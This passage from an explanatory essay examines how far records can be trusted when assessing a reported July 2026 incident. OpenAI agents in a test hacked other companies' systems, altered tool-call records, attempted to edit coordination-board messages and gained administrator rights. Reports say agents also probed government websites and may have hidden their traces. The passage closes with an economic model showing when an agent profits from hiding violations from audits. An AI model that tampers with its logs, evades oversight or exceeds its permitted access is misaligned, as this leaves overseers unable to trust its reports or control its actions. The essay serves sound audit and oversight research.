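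For 93 of 100, this gives an interval of about 86% to 97%. METR reports that it had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, which is a fair central estimate, but the sample alone is also consistent with 87%. METR also says that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. For 99 of 100, the interval is about 94.6% to 99.8%, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample supports. For a margin of two percentage points either way, an assessor would need about 625 messages.

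The interval accounts only for random sampling error. AI agents did the tracing, and if they matched some messages to the wrong action, the true figure is lower.

The sample also tests only actions that produced a message on the board. If an agent ran a command and never mentioned it, there is no message to trace. The result probably extends to such commands, because a transcript that stops early loses all later messages and commands. It doesn't extend to agents that communicated only elsewhere, which would be missing from both sources. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the same software system.

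The agents might also have been able to tamper with the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, some of them had administrator rights on the system that hosted it. METR saw attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and thinks it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board.

#### Container resets and missing times

Some entries disappeared when a container reverted to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. In both sampled cases, the agent later found messages it had written and reasoned that it had no memory of sending them.

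METR used a second method to estimate how much activity the resets had erased. It started from resets whose length it could estimate fairly well and assumed that the others were similar. This gave an estimate of 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. METR then lowered the figure to 3–4% of their activity. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers can't check it.

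An assessor can't assume that such gaps are random. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with altering records had caused some of the resets. If so, some of the missing activity came from the runs where the record mattered most.

The transcripts also gave only an approximate start and end time, not a time for each action. METR reconstructed the action times by finding outputs that had shown an agent the real time and spacing the actions between them evenly. To test the method, it hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes.

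This result overstates the accuracy of the estimates, because known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to predict. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR already had times from the output for ten of them, and those were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, and they were right to within a few minutes. But if a quarter of all the estimates had been badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still have included none of the bad ones about 6% of the time.

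This affects the order of actions between two agents, but not the order within one transcript. If one agent posted a stolen password and another used it two minutes later by the estimated times, an assessor shouldn't conclude much about which agent led the other without further evidence, such as a message that one sent and the other read.

#### OpenAI's word and the AI readers

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI supplied the data METR asked for and assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted. METR noticed no sign of redaction.

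The tracing test gives some independent support. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts from the final set, METR would have found many messages without an author, but it found only one in 100. The support is limited because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, and because a sample of this size would probably have missed a few deleted lines in a transcript. If an outside party had held log heads from July, METR could have checked the transcripts against them.

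OpenAI could also redact METR's report before publication. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The AI readers are a bigger problem. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (fragments of text), so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. These agents used about $400,000 of free credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive.

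GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

These errors matter more when an AI reader reports finding nothing than when it reports that an agent altered a record. A person can check a reported alteration by looking at the transcript, but checking that nothing was missed means rereading all of it. METR's first search for deception missed the altered tool-call records completely, so its failure to find later edits to the stored transcripts is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

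An assessor can estimate how much the readers miss by planting known cases, or by using two different readers. Suppose the first reader finds 96 altered transcripts, the second finds 80, and 64 are on both lists. The second reader caught 64 of the first one's 96, or two thirds, so its 80 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would make the total 120. This works only if the readers miss different transcripts. Two copies of the same model probably miss the same ones, and the estimate would then be too low.

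The verdict on a rule against attacking other companies' systems is clear, because the board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account all show that OpenAI's agents broke it. These records often can't establish whether a particular agent with a clean transcript took part, because a tenth of the activity is missing. They also can't establish whether any agent edited a stored transcript without being detected.

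### Incidents without a denominator

METR's 7% comes from transcripts of a single incident, chosen because the agents had used the board, so it shouldn't be taken as the chance that an agent tampers with its record. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and most never appeared on the board. Those that did shared what they had learned, so the 96 cases aren't independent. Even within this set, the numbers depend on how interest in tampering is defined. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest, while earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50%.

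By contrast, METR's earlier catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intentions. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, but in five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

The 44 aren't a random sample of all such incidents, and even if they were, finding no case of effective erasure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%. Eighteen are the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions in METR's own tests. Another 24 come from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. More importantly, the catalogue includes only cases that someone noticed, so an agent that erased the evidence well would be unlikely to appear in it. METR warns that there may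 be much more severe cases that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

On 1 October 2026, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security published findings that are harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026), the firm spent 48 hours examining public data and found that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Outsiders could no longer access some records of this activity, either because the records no longer existed or because only the account holder could open them.

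The text of The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, unlike its headline, makes clear that the firm could not determine whether this was deliberate. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* also reports the other explanation, that the agents were working around the limits of a test. An agent that was only trying to download some statistics could have left the same gap as one that was trying to hide. OpenAI responded that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research.

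Other records might settle the question of intent. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI holds the agents' reasoning logs and that the affected websites have some records. The reasoning logs would need to be read as cautiously as any account an agent gives of itself, but a stated plan to hide its traffic would be strong evidence of intent. The verdict on intent is undecidable until someone compares these records.

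Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published a similar reconstruction, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, for the research group Transluce the day before Asymmetric's report. They used data from a Portuguese web archive and a service that scans web pages, both of which agents had used to reach other sites. The agents had no control over the company's or the websites' own logs of this traffic, and the outside services let researchers study it without anyone's permission. Cable and colleagues found two failed hacking attempts and no case where agents obtained information that wasn't already public. They rightly limit the second finding to their datasets. If agents did some of their work through private accounts, as Asymmetric reports, the public data would not show it.

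Neither reconstruction includes the number of runs that left no trace or did nothing wrong, so neither can give a rate. To get one, someone would have to pick runs at random from a defined group, such as the runs of one company's coding agents over a month, and compare each transcript with a second record that the agents couldn't access.

### When more audits mean more concealment

Any such rate would also depend on the agents' incentives, because an agent may behave differently when it expects someone to check. Gans and Holden (2026) study this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* The paper is a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains theory rather than measurements.

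In the model, a provider writes an agent's training objective, including the penalties, and decides how often to audit. The agent understands these rules. It can do the task as authorised or break the rules for some gain, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort hiding the evidence. Agents differ in type, so a penalty that deters one may not deter another.

In the standard economic theory of crime, people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An enforcer can therefore inspect rarely if the penalty is large enough. People can't pay fines larger than their wealth, but Gans and Holden point out that an AI provider can set the penalty in the AI's objective as high as it likes.

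Concealment complicates this, as a small example with invented numbers shows. The example is much simpler than the paper's model. The penalty is 20 points of reward. The agent can leave the evidence alone, give up 1 point to hide it lightly so that it survives half the time, or give up 3 points to hide it thoroughly so that it survives a tenth of the time. The middle columns give the total expected loss of reward from breaking the rule.

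| Runs audited | No hiding | Light hiding | Thorough hiding | Chance of getting caught with the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5% |

An agent that gains 2 points from breaking the rule breaks it when the provider audits 5% of runs but not when the provider audits 20%. An agent that gains 5 points breaks the rule in all three cases. When the provider audits ten times as many runs, this agent switches from not hiding the violation to hiding it thoroughly, and the provider catches it exactly as often as before.

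The paper's central result is that stronger audits deter some violations and make the remaining ones better hidden. More audits could raise t, the chance that a misbehaving agent removes the entry, in the earlier calculation of what a clean transcript is worth.

Gans and Holden also find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives whatever the agent does to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the provider will audit. In the example, the provider could audit only 5% of runs and raise the penalty to 500. Even an agent that hid its actions thoroughly would then lose 5.5 points on average, more than the 5-point gain. But an agent that could tell which runs would not be audited would break the rule in those.

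If the agent can also erase all the evidence at a loss of 4 points, no penalty can deter it, because it can avoid the penalty and still come out a point ahead. Gans and Holden conclude that the provider then has to reduce the gain or make concealment harder. If the agent earned 2 points for stopping and reporting that it couldn't finish, breaking the rule would earn it only 3 points more than stopping, which is less than the 4 it would lose by erasing the evidence. Moving the log out of the task's reach prevents the agent from erasing it, or at least makes erasing it harder.

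The paper applies the model to the July attack. METR reports that 30–40% of the test's tasks were probably impossible by the intended route, and an agent given one of these tasks could not earn credit honestly. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes the paper's argument that an agent can expect to do better by cheating than by stopping if the worst outcome of cheating is losing a reward it couldn't have earned anyway.

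The agents also put a large part of their effort into defeating a check that didn't exist. They had read a published description of the benchmark and expected OpenAI's scorer to look at how they had solved the task, but it never did. So an agent's concealment depends on the audits it expects, which may differ from the ones the provider carries out.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the agent calculates carefully and pursues the objective as written. Training doesn't reliably produce such an agent, and a penalty of 500 in the objective may not make a trained agent a hundred times as cautious as a penalty of 5. The July agents did respond to expected oversight much as the model predicts, but that is only one incident, and Gans and Holden wrote the paper after it.

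The model still gives assessors a reason to be careful with trends. If a company doubles its audits and finds half as many violations per audit, the agents may be behaving better or hiding better, and the audit results alone can't show which. To find out, the company would need to check some of the runs that passed the audit against a record that the agents could neither reach nor predict, such as an outside service's log of the requests it received.
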